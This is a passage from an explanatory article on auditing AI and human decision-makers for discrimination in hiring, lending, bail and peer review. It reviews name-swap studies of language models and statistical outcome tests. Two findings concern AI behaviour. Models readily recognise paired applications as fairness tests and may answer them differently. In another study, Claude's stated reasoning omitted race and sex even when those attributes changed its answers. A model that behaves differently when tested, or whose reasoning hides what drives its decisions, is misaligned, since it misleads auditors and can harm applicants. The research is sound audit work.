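GPT-oss-120b gave different answers to the two names in 11.7% of pairs and Llama-3.3-70B in only 3.7%, but the two models have the same small approval gap. An auditor who looked only at approval rates would consider them equally fair.

The last column is a calculation from the published counts. Nobody can yet compare it with the actual noise, because the researchers ran each application only once, at temperature zero, and treated the answers as deterministic. If the answers were deterministic, every model in the table would have a name effect that runs in both directions. But Morla and colleagues sent three identical requests at temperature zero to a model on their own computer and got two different decisions. Each pair also had its own randomly chosen names, so some disagreements may come from a particular name rather than from race. Running a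 few thousand of the applications again under the same names would show how much of the disagreement is noise.

### What name-swapping audits have found

*Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023), from the AI company Anthropic, was the first large audit of this kind. It used a language model to write prompt templates for 70 yes-or-no decisions, from job offers to visas. Filling in each template with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial groups produced 9,450 prompts for Claude 2.0. The model was more likely to answer yes for women, non-binary people and people who were not White, and less likely to answer yes for people over 60. The effects of race were much smaller when the prompt contained a name typical of the group instead of a label such as "Black". Adding a reminder to the prompt that discrimination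 is illegal removed most of the differences.

Jiafu An and colleagues used five models to score about 361,000 fictitious résumés. They randomised the qualifications as well as the names, so they compared group averages instead of pairs of résumés that differed only in name. According to their VoxDev summary, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on a 100-point scale were 0.38 points higher for Black women than for White men, 0.22 higher for White women, and 0.30 lower for Black men. Differences this small can matter when many applicants are close to a cutoff. If an employer interviewed everyone who scored at least 80, a Black man's chance of an interview would be 1.4 percentage points lower than a White man's, and a Black woman's would be 1.7 points higher.

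Telling models not to discriminate did not reliably stop them from doing so. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models real résumés with instructions not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, the racial gap was below 2% for all four open models. Adding the name, location and culture of a real company, Meta, raised it to 11% for Mistral Small and to between 6% and 9% for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The racial gaps favoured Black applicants, and generally smaller gaps also favoured women. Asking the three commercial models to reason before answering removed the racial gap, but it returned when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

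Karvonen and Marks also read Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning for 63 résumés on which its answer changed with the applicant's race or sex. The reasoning never mentioned either attribute, so an auditor who relied on it would have missed all 63 cases, which can be found by comparing the model's two answers for each résumé.

The 2026 audits mostly found smaller effects. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* found that only GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, significantly favoured White names. Nine of the thirteen later models significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 percentage points, though two of those results are no longer significant after correcting for multiple tests. For comparison, Kline and colleagues' field experiment with large US employers found a 1.6-point gap in favour of White names.

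Morla and colleagues' AgentFairBench, from June 2026, covers 7,909 decisions by four models in hiring, lending and medical triage. Only four of its 34 combinations of model, domain and instruction showed a significant difference between groups, all in hiring. White men's names had the lowest average score in all four, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. In one combination, Claude Sonnet advanced 50% of applications with White men's names and 65% of those with Black women's names, a ratio of 0.77. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a rule-of-thumb sign of adverse impact. Each group had only five names, so the researchers can't separate the effect of race and sex from that of the particular names.

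Vohra and Ravikiran took the most care with null results in their September 2026 audit. They sent 40,726 requests to five models: two with published weights (Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5-397B) and three without (Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra). In the same three domains, the models rated applications, accepted or rejected them, and ranked them in sets of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction. In hiring, the models shortlisted 56% of applications, and the rate for Black names was 0.2 percentage points lower than for White names, with a 95% interval from 0.5 points lower to 0.2 points higher.

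The auditors tested their method by adding artificial biases of known size to the triage rankings. When they added a bias of 0.50 standard deviations, the method estimated 0.48, and when they added 0.25, it estimated 0.19. For a bias of 0.10, the estimate was 0.08, but the interval included zero. The audit therefore provides good evidence against large differences in rankings and weaker evidence against small ones.

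The yes-or-no result is also limited because each domain had only twelve base files. The very narrow interval suggests that nearly every hiring file got the same answer whatever the name. A name could raise the cutoff noticeably without changing any answers if none of the twelve files was close to it. With thousands of postings, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* was more likely to include borderline cases, which may be one reason it found differences that Vohra and Ravikiran did not. An auditor should report how many files were close enough to the cutoff for a name to change the answer.

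### Why the audits disagree about direction

The model's age explains only part of the disagreement, because even audits of nominally the same model conflict. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave women higher scores than men in An and colleagues' study, but in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* its rate of yes decisions was 1.9 percentage points higher for men. The first study asked for scores and the second for decisions, and they used different files and possibly different versions of the model.

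Lukk (2026), in *FairFund-Bench*, proposes that the form of the question affects which groups a model favours. Lukk wrote 600 appeals for money to cover rent, medical bills or education and gave them to 14 models. The models favoured ethnic minorities when they rated appeals one at a time, but penalised some of the same groups when they ranked appeals side by side. An earlier audit by Nghiem and colleagues similarly found that models chose women more often from a list of candidates but suggested lower salaries for them.

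Vohra and Ravikiran designed their audit to test Lukk's explanation in hiring, lending and triage, and they did not find the reversal. In hiring, their extra data rule out a ranking penalty as large as the largest Lukk found, but their lending and triage data do not. When they ran Lukk's own appeals through their five models, both effects had the same direction as in the original study, though neither was statistically significant. Something about charity appeals may therefore matter. Vohra and Ravikiran also allowed ties, whereas earlier audits often forced the model to choose.

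Asking a model to choose between two candidates seems to reveal preferences that rating each one separately does not. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, gave 22 models pairs of CVs for 70 occupations, then swapped the male and female names and asked again. Every model chose women more often, on average 56.9% of the time. When the same models rated each CV separately, the gender difference was negligible. A model that passes an audit of its ratings may therefore still make biased choices when an employer asks it to choose between candidates.

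When a system compares applications side by side, their order can also affect the result. Rozado's models chose the first CV in the prompt 63.5% of the time, so an auditor who always listed the woman first would greatly overstate the preference for women. In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings of four applications, being listed first improved an application's rank by about a tenth of a place, roughly twice the largest effect of race or sex, although the difference between the two effects was not statistically clear. An audit therefore needs to put each group in each position equally often.

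The text around the application can also change which group the system favours. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* found that job advertisements with inclusive language led models to favour candidates who were not White, while advertisements that stressed cultural fit led them to favour White candidates. But Tamkin and colleagues rewrote their prompts in several styles and found that only the size of the effect changed.

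Some audits test résumé search, in which software retrieves the documents that best match a job description. Wilson and Caliskan (2025) simulated such a search in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* and found significant discrimination by some systems, especially against Black men. A vendor may use résumé search to select applications before a language model reads any of them, and an audit of the language model alone would not detect discrimination at that stage.

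The published results therefore don't support a general claim that language models favour or penalise a particular race. They suggest that modern models often favour women slightly, but this depends on the model and the question. An auditor has to test the version, prompt and form of answer that the employer uses.

### What a name does not capture

A name is a weak signal of group and also carries other information. Morla and colleagues asked four models and ten people to identify the race that each name in the study suggested, and all got every name right. But the names also suggested social class. Two of the models rated the Hispanic names as belonging to people born abroad, one in 70% of its ratings and the other in 100%, so a difference in how a system treats those names could be due to perceived immigration status.

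Applications also reveal group through details other than names. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites evidence that models make racist decisions based on dialect alone, and that they can infer demographic traits from the prose of résumés without names. Swapping names leaves these signals unchanged. If the prose suggests a woman, the model may still infer that the applicant is a woman when the name is a man's, and the test will then underestimate the effect of sex.

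The auditor can vary these signals directly. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from résumés and added membership in a college's alumni network. Open models favoured applicants from Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, over applicants from Georgetown and Emory. Colleges differ in more than race, but the gap shrank when the researchers neutralised the part of each model's internal activity that represents race. They had located that part using separate examples that mentioned no colleges.

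With a conventional scoring model, an auditor can change all the suspected signals at once. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) scores each applicant twice, first with the real data and then with the protected traits and their known proxies set to the values of the advantaged group. The method flags a decision if the second score falls on the other side of the cutoff. Barach first tried flagging applicants when protected traits made up a large share of their score, but this did worse than chance at finding the decisions that would change, because even a large effect doesn't change the decision when the score is far from the cutoff. Scoring applicants twice can't detect a proxy that the auditor doesn't include.

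### When the model recognises the test

Language models can often tell that four CVs differing only in the name are a test of bias. This can distort the measurement, because a model may answer an obvious test differently from ordinary applications. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models their own earlier prompts and asked what each request was for, once as a multiple-choice question and once as an open-ended one.

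| What the prompt contained | Called it a fairness test, multiple choice | Called it a fairness test, own words | Ranked all applications equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One application under four names of different races | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| One application four times, with only a hobby or neighbourhood changed | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| Four different applications, names of different races | 70% | 2% | 0% |
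| Four different applications, names from one group | 74% | 5% | 0% |
| A single application | 10% to 96%, depending on the model | 0% | not applicable |

The models ranked otherwise identical applications equal every time, whether the detail that differed was race or a hobby. Ranking them equal may be the correct answer, so a tie on an obvious test is not evidence that the model is fair or that it is hiding a preference.

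The multiple-choice question measures recognition poorly, since the models chose "fairness test" for 74% of prompts that contained no contrast between groups. The models' own descriptions are more believable, but they still show only how a model describes a prompt afterwards. Recognition could influence an answer without appearing in either measure.

Hiding the comparison from the model can change the result. When Lukk's models divided $10,000 among several appeals, the average racial gap was $36 if the appeals differed only in the name and $121 if they also differed in content. The within-model cycle test has an advantage because the model sees only one application per session, and no model shown a single application spontaneously described it as a fairness test. Realistic files and the employer's own prompt should make the model even less likely to recognize the test.

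### When decision records are the only option

An auditor can only query a system that still exists, and providers can retire a model at short notice. Facchini found that providers promised between zero and six months' warning, and failed to give the promised notice in both cases that could be checked. An applicant who sues years after a rejection may have only the records to rely on.

An outsider can send CVs to a public language model, but this may not reproduce an employer's product built on that model, because the outsider may not know the employer's prompt, its filters or the documents the product retrieves. In lending, an invented applicant has no credit history to look up. Swapping names also cannot test a system that does not receive them, such as the pymetrics models that score how people play games. To test those models, an auditor needs real players' results and a record of each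 player's group.

Measuring the total effect on a group also requires records. A model could give every CV the same answer under a man's and a woman's name but still reject women more often, because it penalises employment gaps and more women have them. Morla and colleagues therefore describe their benchmark as a screen to run before deployment, and say it can't replace calculating selection rates among real applicants.

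If an employer stores the exact text of every application and can still run the model version that evaluated it, an auditor can calculate approval rates from the original decisions, then resubmit the same applications with the names changed.

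## Adding records of repayment or job performance

A lender eventually learns which of its borrowers repaid, and an employer learns how the people it hired performed. With these records, an auditor can check whether a decision-maker's low expectations of a group were accurate, which past decisions alone or tests that swap the names on applications can't show. The auditor usually has to get the records from the lender or employer, since the public mortgage files list decisions but not repayments.

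### Becker's outcome test

Gary Becker, who introduced the taste-based account of discrimination, also proposed the outcome test, the standard way to use records of repayment or job performance. The auditor compares how often accepted applicants from each group succeed. If a bank's Black borrowers repay more often than its White borrowers, the bank may be refusing Black applicants whom it would have accepted had they been White.

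That reasoning is sound for applicants right at the cutoff, but auditors usually have only the average outcome for everyone accepted. Suppose a lender accepts applicants from two groups if their chance of repaying is at least 50%. Applicants from group A have either a 90% or a 40% chance, and applicants from group B have either a 60% or a 40% chance. Accepted applicants therefore repay at rates of 90% in A and 60% in B, and an outcome test would suggest that A faces a higher standard, although both groups face the same one. If the lender raised its cutoff for B to 55%, B would face the higher standard, but every decision would stay the same and the test would still suggest discrimination against A.

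Economists call this problem infra-marginality. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, show that adding decision rates does not always solve it. They study police searches, where a lower cutoff is the harsher treatment. In one example, officers search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue drivers, and find contraband in 39% and 44% of those searches. Cutoffs of 30% for red drivers and 35% for blue drivers can produce these figures. So can cutoffs of 30% and 25%, if guilty and innocent drivers are easier to tell apart in the blue group. The same four percentages are therefore consistent with discrimination against either group.

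### Estimating cutoffs from many police departments

Simoiu and colleagues' solution, the threshold test, estimates the cutoffs and the spread of risk together. They assume that an officer in department *d* who stops a driver of race *r* estimates the probability *p* that the driver has contraband. Across drivers, *p* follows a beta distribution (a flexible curve between 0 and 1) with mean φ and a second parameter, λ, that is larger when drivers are more alike. The officer searches when *p* is at least the cutoff *t*, and the search succeeds with probability *p*.

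Each combination of race and department then has three unknowns (φ, λ and *t*) but only two observed figures, the search rate and the success rate. Simoiu and colleagues reduce the number of unknowns by assuming that race and department effects add up:

log-odds of φ = (race effect) + (department effect), and ln λ = (race effect) + (department effect).

For 100 departments and four racial groups, this leaves 606 unknowns and 800 observed rates. The cutoffs can still differ for every combination.

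They applied the test to 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina between 2009 and 2014.

| Drivers | Searched | Searches that found contraband | Estimated cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

Officers seem to have searched Black and Hispanic drivers on much weaker suspicion than they required for White drivers. The outcome test alone would also have suggested discrimination against Asian drivers, but the estimated cutoff for searching them is close to the one for White drivers.

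In Raleigh, the outcome test probably misidentified which drivers police searched on weaker evidence. Searches of Black drivers found contraband more often than searches of White drivers (16% against 13%), which suggests a lower standard for searching White drivers. But the threshold test estimated that police searched Black drivers when the chance of finding contraband was at least 6%, and White drivers when it was at least 9%. More of the Black drivers were very likely to have contraband, perhaps because it was in plain view, and these cases raised the success rate for searches of Black drivers.

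The estimates barely changed when Simoiu and colleagues simulated officers whose cutoffs varied randomly from stop to stop. Variation related to race would be a bigger problem. If officers searched more readily at night, when they also stopped more Black drivers, the test could indicate discrimination when the difference was due to the time of day. Gaebler and Goel add that the results are sensitive to the exact form of the model and that the data alone do not determine them.

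To use the test on lending, an auditor could replace departments with lenders. But a comparison of only two groups, such as men and women, has two more unknowns than observed rates no matter how many lenders it covers, so the auditor's starting assumptions would have to supply the missing information. Records from a single lender also provide too few observed rates to determine the unknowns, regardless of the number of groups.

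### Requiring approval rates and outcomes to agree

Gaebler and Goel's robust test needs only each group's approval rate and the success rate of its accepted applicants, all from one decision-maker. The auditor infers a higher standard for group B only if B has a lower approval rate than group A and its accepted applicants succeed more often. Any other combination is inconclusive or suggests a higher standard for group A.

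The test relies on the monotone likelihood ratio property. Let *r* be an applicant's chance of repaying, given everything the lender knows, and let *f*_A(*r*) and *f*_B(*r*) describe how common each value of *r* is in the two groups. The condition is that

*f*_B(*r*) / *f*_A(*r*)

either never falls or never rises as *r* increases. In other words, if an auditor sorted all applicants from least to most likely to repay, B's share of them would move in only one direction.

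The condition implies that the group with the higher base rate has at least as large a share of its applicants above any given cutoff, and that those applicants repay at least as often. Suppose B's cutoff is no higher than A's. If B has the higher base rate, the lender must approve at least as large a share of B as of A. If B has the lower base rate, its accepted applicants cannot repay more often than A's. So if B has both a lower approval rate and a higher repayment rate, its cutoff must be higher than A's.

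A small change to the 50% example shows how the test can fail. Suppose 40 of A's 100 applicants have a 90% chance of repaying and 60 have a 40% chance, while 50 of B's 100 applicants have a 60% chance and 50 have a 40% chance. With a 50% cutoff for everyone, the lender approves 40% of A and 50% of B, and A's borrowers repay more often. The auditor would wrongly infer that A faces a higher standard. The condition does not hold here because A's share of applicants falls from 55% at a repayment chance of 40% to zero at 60%, then rises to 100% at 90%.

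Gaebler and Goel checked the condition with estimated risks from an online lending platform, law school admissions, bail decisions and police stops, and it held approximately in all four. When they simulated many pairs of cutoffs on these data, the robust test's conclusive results were almost always in the right direction, while the ordinary outcome test often indicated discrimination against the group that decision-makers had favoured. The robust test was inconclusive more often when the groups' base rates were far apart. The risk estimates are imperfect. The lending data, for example, include repayment only for people who received loans.

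The result also holds without a sharp cutoff, as long as the chance of a yes rises smoothly with *r* in a similar way for both groups. It therefore applies to a language model whose answers vary between runs, unless its answers are noisier for one group.

Gaebler and Goel's largest application of the test covered 2.8 million police stops in California in 2022. The test indicated that 33 of 56 agencies discriminated against Black people and 32 against Hispanic people. The ordinary outcome test would have suggested that about a third of the agencies searched White people on weaker evidence than Black people.

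#### What repayment would reveal about the lenders in the opening example

At the start, three lenders each approved 60 applicants from group A and 40 from group B, but their reasons differed. Of the 60 approved from A, 42 (70%) would repay. The table adds a fourth lender, which correctly assumes that only a third of group B repays.

| Why B has fewer approvals | Approved from B | Repayment rate of those approved | Result of the robust test |
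|---|---|---|---|
| Higher cutoff for B | 40 | 80% | Higher standard for B |
| Base rate for B that is too low | 40 | 80% | Higher standard for B |
| Less informative files for B | 40 | 80% | Higher standard for B |
| Accurate, lower base rate for B | 32 | 67% | Inconclusive |

The test can use repayment records to tell the accurate base rate from the false one. The lender with the false base rate accepts applicants from B only if their true chance of repaying is above 57%, compared with 40% for A, so the test correctly shows that B faces a higher standard in practice.

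The result is wrong for the lender with less informative files. That lender applies the same 40% cutoff to everyone, and its data violate the likelihood-ratio condition. The auditor would have to find out whether B's files lacked the information that separates middling applicants from weak ones.

Repayment rates alone also cannot distinguish the false base rate from the higher cutoff, because both lenders accept the same people. The lenders' scores could distinguish them. The lender with the false base rate would have predicted that 67% of its borrowers from B would repay, when 80% did. The lender with the higher cutoff would have correctly predicted 80%. Comparing predicted with actual repayment is less reliable for language models, whose stated probabilities may not match their decisions.

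Yu and Saint-Jacques (2022), in *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace*, adapted the logic of the outcome test to two LinkedIn algorithms whose objectives and scores they knew. One algorithm, which alerts members to new jobs, predicts whether a member will apply and whether a recruiter will then pay attention to the application. They wanted to measure only the bias that the algorithm adds, not any bias among recruiters. If recruiters ignored good applications from women, the algorithm could predict this accurately and still pass the test. The same problem arises when an employer measures performance by supervisors' ratings.

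### Testing peer review at a machine-learning conference

Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026), in *Bias at the Borderline*, applied the robust test to paper selection at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Reviewers score each submission, and an area chair decides the cases that the scores leave open. They studied 10,416 of these borderline papers from 2019 to 2025. Papers with no author from a top-25 institution were 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points less likely to be accepted than other papers with the same scores.

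If chairs held one group's papers to a higher standard, that group's accepted papers should have done better later. Ibrahim and colleagues ran 27 tests covering institutional prestige, country and gender. They measured citations, novelty, how far a paper disrupted its field and, for rejected papers, where they eventually appeared. None of the tests showed both lower acceptance and better outcomes, as the robust test requires. Accepted papers without a top-institution author received fewer citations than other accepted papers with similar scores.

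The country comparison shows how much the second requirement matters. Accepted papers from outside a group of Western, rich, democratic countries received more citations than expected, so an ordinary outcome test would have indicated discrimination against them. But chairs had accepted these papers slightly more often than other papers with the same scores, so Ibrahim and colleagues did not conclude that chairs held them to a higher standard.

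The acceptance gap for prestige was 3.4 points among papers whose authors had posted a public preprint before the decision, and 0.2 points among the rest. Reviewing at ICLR is meant to be anonymous, but a preprint can reveal who wrote a paper. Chairs may therefore have treated a famous institution as a sign of quality. If that assumption was accurate, this would be the kind of statistical discrimination that the robust test cannot detect, like the fourth lender's.

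The evidence has other limits. The acceptance gap was not distinguishable from chance in a stricter test of the 2019–2025 data, although a gap of 2.8 points among 2026 submissions was distinguishable. Citations also depend on how well known the authors are, which could hide a higher standard. Ibrahim and colleagues compared papers with similar scores instead of using raw acceptance rates, so Gaebler and Goel's proof does not cover their design exactly.

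### When outcomes are missing for rejected applicants

ICLR publishes its rejected submissions, and many later appear elsewhere, so researchers can follow what happens to them. A lender, however, never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. The outcome, threshold and robust tests avoid this problem by using only the outcomes of accepted people. But an auditor has to fill in the missing outcomes to check whether applicants who would have repaid had the same chance of approval in each group.

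Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, found a way to do this for bail decisions in New York City. They built a race-blind algorithm that recommends which defendants to release before trial. They define misconduct as missing court or being arrested again, which nobody can observe for defendants a judge kept in jail.

For each race, they need two quantities that the missing outcomes hide:

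- μ, the share of all defendants who would commit misconduct if released, and
- ρ, the share who would commit misconduct *and* whom the algorithm recommends releasing.

The algorithm recommends releasing a share *T* of defendants. This includes ρ/μ of those who would commit misconduct and (*T* − ρ)/(1 − μ) of those who would not. The auditor can compare each of these two rates by race and average the two gaps, weighting each gap by the share of all defendants it covers.

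To estimate μ and ρ, Arnold and colleagues relied on the court's almost random assignment of cases, which gave each judge a similar group of defendants. If one judge had released everyone, that judge's cases would have shown the outcomes for a typical group. No judge did, so the researchers extended the trend among lenient judges to a release rate of 100%. For example, suppose loan officers who approve 70%, 80% and 90% of similar applicants see default rates of 12%, 14% and 16%. A straight line through these points predicts a default rate of 18% if an officer approved everyone.

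With 595,186 cases and 268 judges, the estimates of μ were 0.346 for White defendants and 0.436 for Black defendants, and those of ρ were 0.226 and 0.213. Dividing ρ by μ shows that, among defendants who would commit misconduct, the algorithm recommended releasing about 65% of White and 49% of Black defendants. Its overall release rate was 10.4 percentage points higher for White defendants, and 7.9 points of that gap remained when comparing defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Using only released defendants would have lowered the estimate by 1.2 points, so the missing outcomes mattered little in this case.

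This measure also covers disparities that arise without a separate cutoff for each group. The fourth lender uses one cutoff and accurate base rates, but it approves 84% of the people from A who would repay and only 64% of those from B. Arnold and colleagues would count that difference as discrimination, but the robust test would not detect it.

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, trace such gaps to an algorithm's inputs. Black defendants were more likely to have a past felony conviction than White defendants with the same potential for misconduct, so an algorithm that raised risk scores for past convictions gave Black defendants higher scores. With a conventional algorithm, the difference was 2.5 percentage points, or 8%. Subtracting the part of each input linked to race among defendants with the same potential for misconduct removed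 the difference, and correcting for the missing outcomes helped reduce the squared prediction error by 12.1%. But the adjustment uses race explicitly, which could expose its user to a disparate treatment claim.

An auditor can use the method on lending or hiring if cases go to decision-makers almost at random and some of those decision-makers accept nearly everyone. A lender whose model applies one rule to every application has no such variation between decision-makers. The lender could create variation by approving a random sample of the applicants its model would refuse, but it would have to bear the extra losses.

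### Comparing choices with the true state

Unlike the cycle test, tests that use the true state need no comparator, because the outcomes limit which beliefs are plausible.

#### Prejudice

Martin and Marx (2022), in *A Robust Test of Prejudice for Discrimination Experiments*, derive conditions on average outcomes that reveal prejudice whatever the decision-maker learned about people in each group. Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, describes their result as bounds on the cutoff for each group. The reason such bounds exist is simple. If a decision-maker has accurate beliefs and accepts only people above its cutoff, the success rate of those it accepts cannot be below the cutoff, and the success rate of those it rejects cannot be above it:

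success rate of the rejected ≤ cutoff ≤ success rate of the accepted.

If the ranges for two groups don't overlap, no single cutoff can explain the decisions. For example, a lender that accepts men who repay 55% of the time and rejects women who would have repaid 65% of the time must have a higher cutoff for women.

The bounds assume nothing about the objective except a preference for applicants who succeed, and they allow for any private information, but they are wide. For the three lenders in the opening example, they run from 20% to 70% for group A and from 30% to 80% for group B. An auditor using them would correctly avoid accusing the lender with less informative files, but would also miss the lender with a separate cutoff.

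Computing the bounds also requires outcomes for rejected people, which are easiest to get in an experiment. Martin and Marx demonstrate their test on a laboratory study of hiring and on Bertrand and Mullainathan's field experiment with names.

#### Machine-learning systems with a known objective

In *Modeling Machine Learning*, Caplin, Martin and Marx (2025) tested a neural network trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. They knew its objective because they set it in training, and they treated the label on each of the 112,120 images as the true state. They made no assumption about what the network could learn from an image.

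The researchers first checked whether replacing every instance of one prediction with another would reduce the network's average loss. If so, the network is not making good use of what it has learned. As in the credit model described earlier, unequal training weights shift the best score away from the belief. The network's original developers gave about 99% of the weight to images that show pneumonia, so a reported score of 92% corresponds to a belief of 10%. The network's scores closely followed the expected pattern for weights from 50% to 99%, so it behaved as if it had accurate beliefs and minimised its expected loss.

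The network failed a second test, of whether it learned as well as it could for each objective. After score adjustment, a network trained with a lower weight on pneumonia always did better than one trained with a higher weight, even when both were judged by the higher weight. Caplin and colleagues could explain this only by supposing that the network acts as if it is penalized for some kinds of learning.

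Two versions of a model trained with different penalties for errors may therefore differ in what they learn as well as in their cutoffs, which would make them unsuitable for the cycle test. The experiment did not compare demographic groups, but an auditor who knew a lender's objective could run the first check separately on each group.

#### Prediction mistakes

Rambachan's test also allows any private information but does not require the auditor to know the objective. The auditor has to specify which characteristics may affect the decision-maker's cutoff. For example, a judge might have different cutoffs for Black and White defendants, while a defendant's past record affects only the judge's estimate of risk. The auditor must also put an upper limit on how bad the rejected people's outcomes could have been.

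In lending, the condition is that within each group whose cutoff may differ,

highest default rate among accepted types ≤ lowest upper limit on the default rate among refused types,

where a type is a set of applicants with the same recorded characteristics. Suppose a lender accepts women with short work histories, 40% of whom default, and refuses some women with long work histories, of whom at most 25% would have defaulted. No cutoff for women could justify both decisions if the lender's beliefs were accurate. Like a cycle, this is a conflict between two rankings, but the actual outcomes take the place of the second decision-maker.

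Rambachan proves that the auditor needs both assumptions. If every characteristic may affect the cutoff, differences in the cutoff can generally explain the choices. If the missing outcomes could take any value, the decision-maker might have known who would default.

Rambachan used the near-random assignment of judges to bound the missing outcomes, and estimated that at least 20% of New York City judges made systematic mistakes in predicting who would miss court. These judges reacted too little to the difference between very low-risk and very high-risk defendants. A positive result can also mean that the auditor was wrong about which characteristics affect the cutoff. The law could help the auditor choose these characteristics, since it limits what a lender or employer may consider.

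### How the tests compare

| Test | Data needed | Main assumptions | What a positive result means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle test, when it finds a reversal | Two systems' decisions on the same cases, and each applicant's group | Both systems share beliefs about each case and have stable cutoffs | At least one system has a different cutoff for one group, but not which system |
| Outcome test | Outcomes of accepted applicants in each group | Average outcomes reflect outcomes at the cutoff | The group with better outcomes may face a higher standard |
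| Threshold test | Decision and success rates for several groups across many lenders or departments | Risk follows a beta distribution, and group and department effects add up | The estimated cutoffs differ between groups |
| Robust test | One decision-maker's approval and success rates for each group | The monotone likelihood ratio property holds | One group faces a higher standard, because of a separate cutoff or a false belief |
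| Comparison of equally qualified people | The system's recommendations, outcomes for some people, and near-random assignment of cases to decision-makers | The trend among lenient decision-makers continues to an acceptance rate of 100% | People who would turn out the same get different recommendations by group, whatever the cause |
| Bounds on each group's cutoff | Outcomes for both accepted and rejected people | Beliefs are accurate | No single cutoff can explain the decisions |
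| Check of predictions against a known objective | The system's predictions, its objective and the true state of every case | The recorded states are correct | The system's predictions do not suit its objective |
| Test for prediction mistakes | Decisions, recorded characteristics, outcomes of accepted people and limits on the missing outcomes | Only specified characteristics affect the cutoff | The system makes systematic mistakes, or its cutoff depends on something else |
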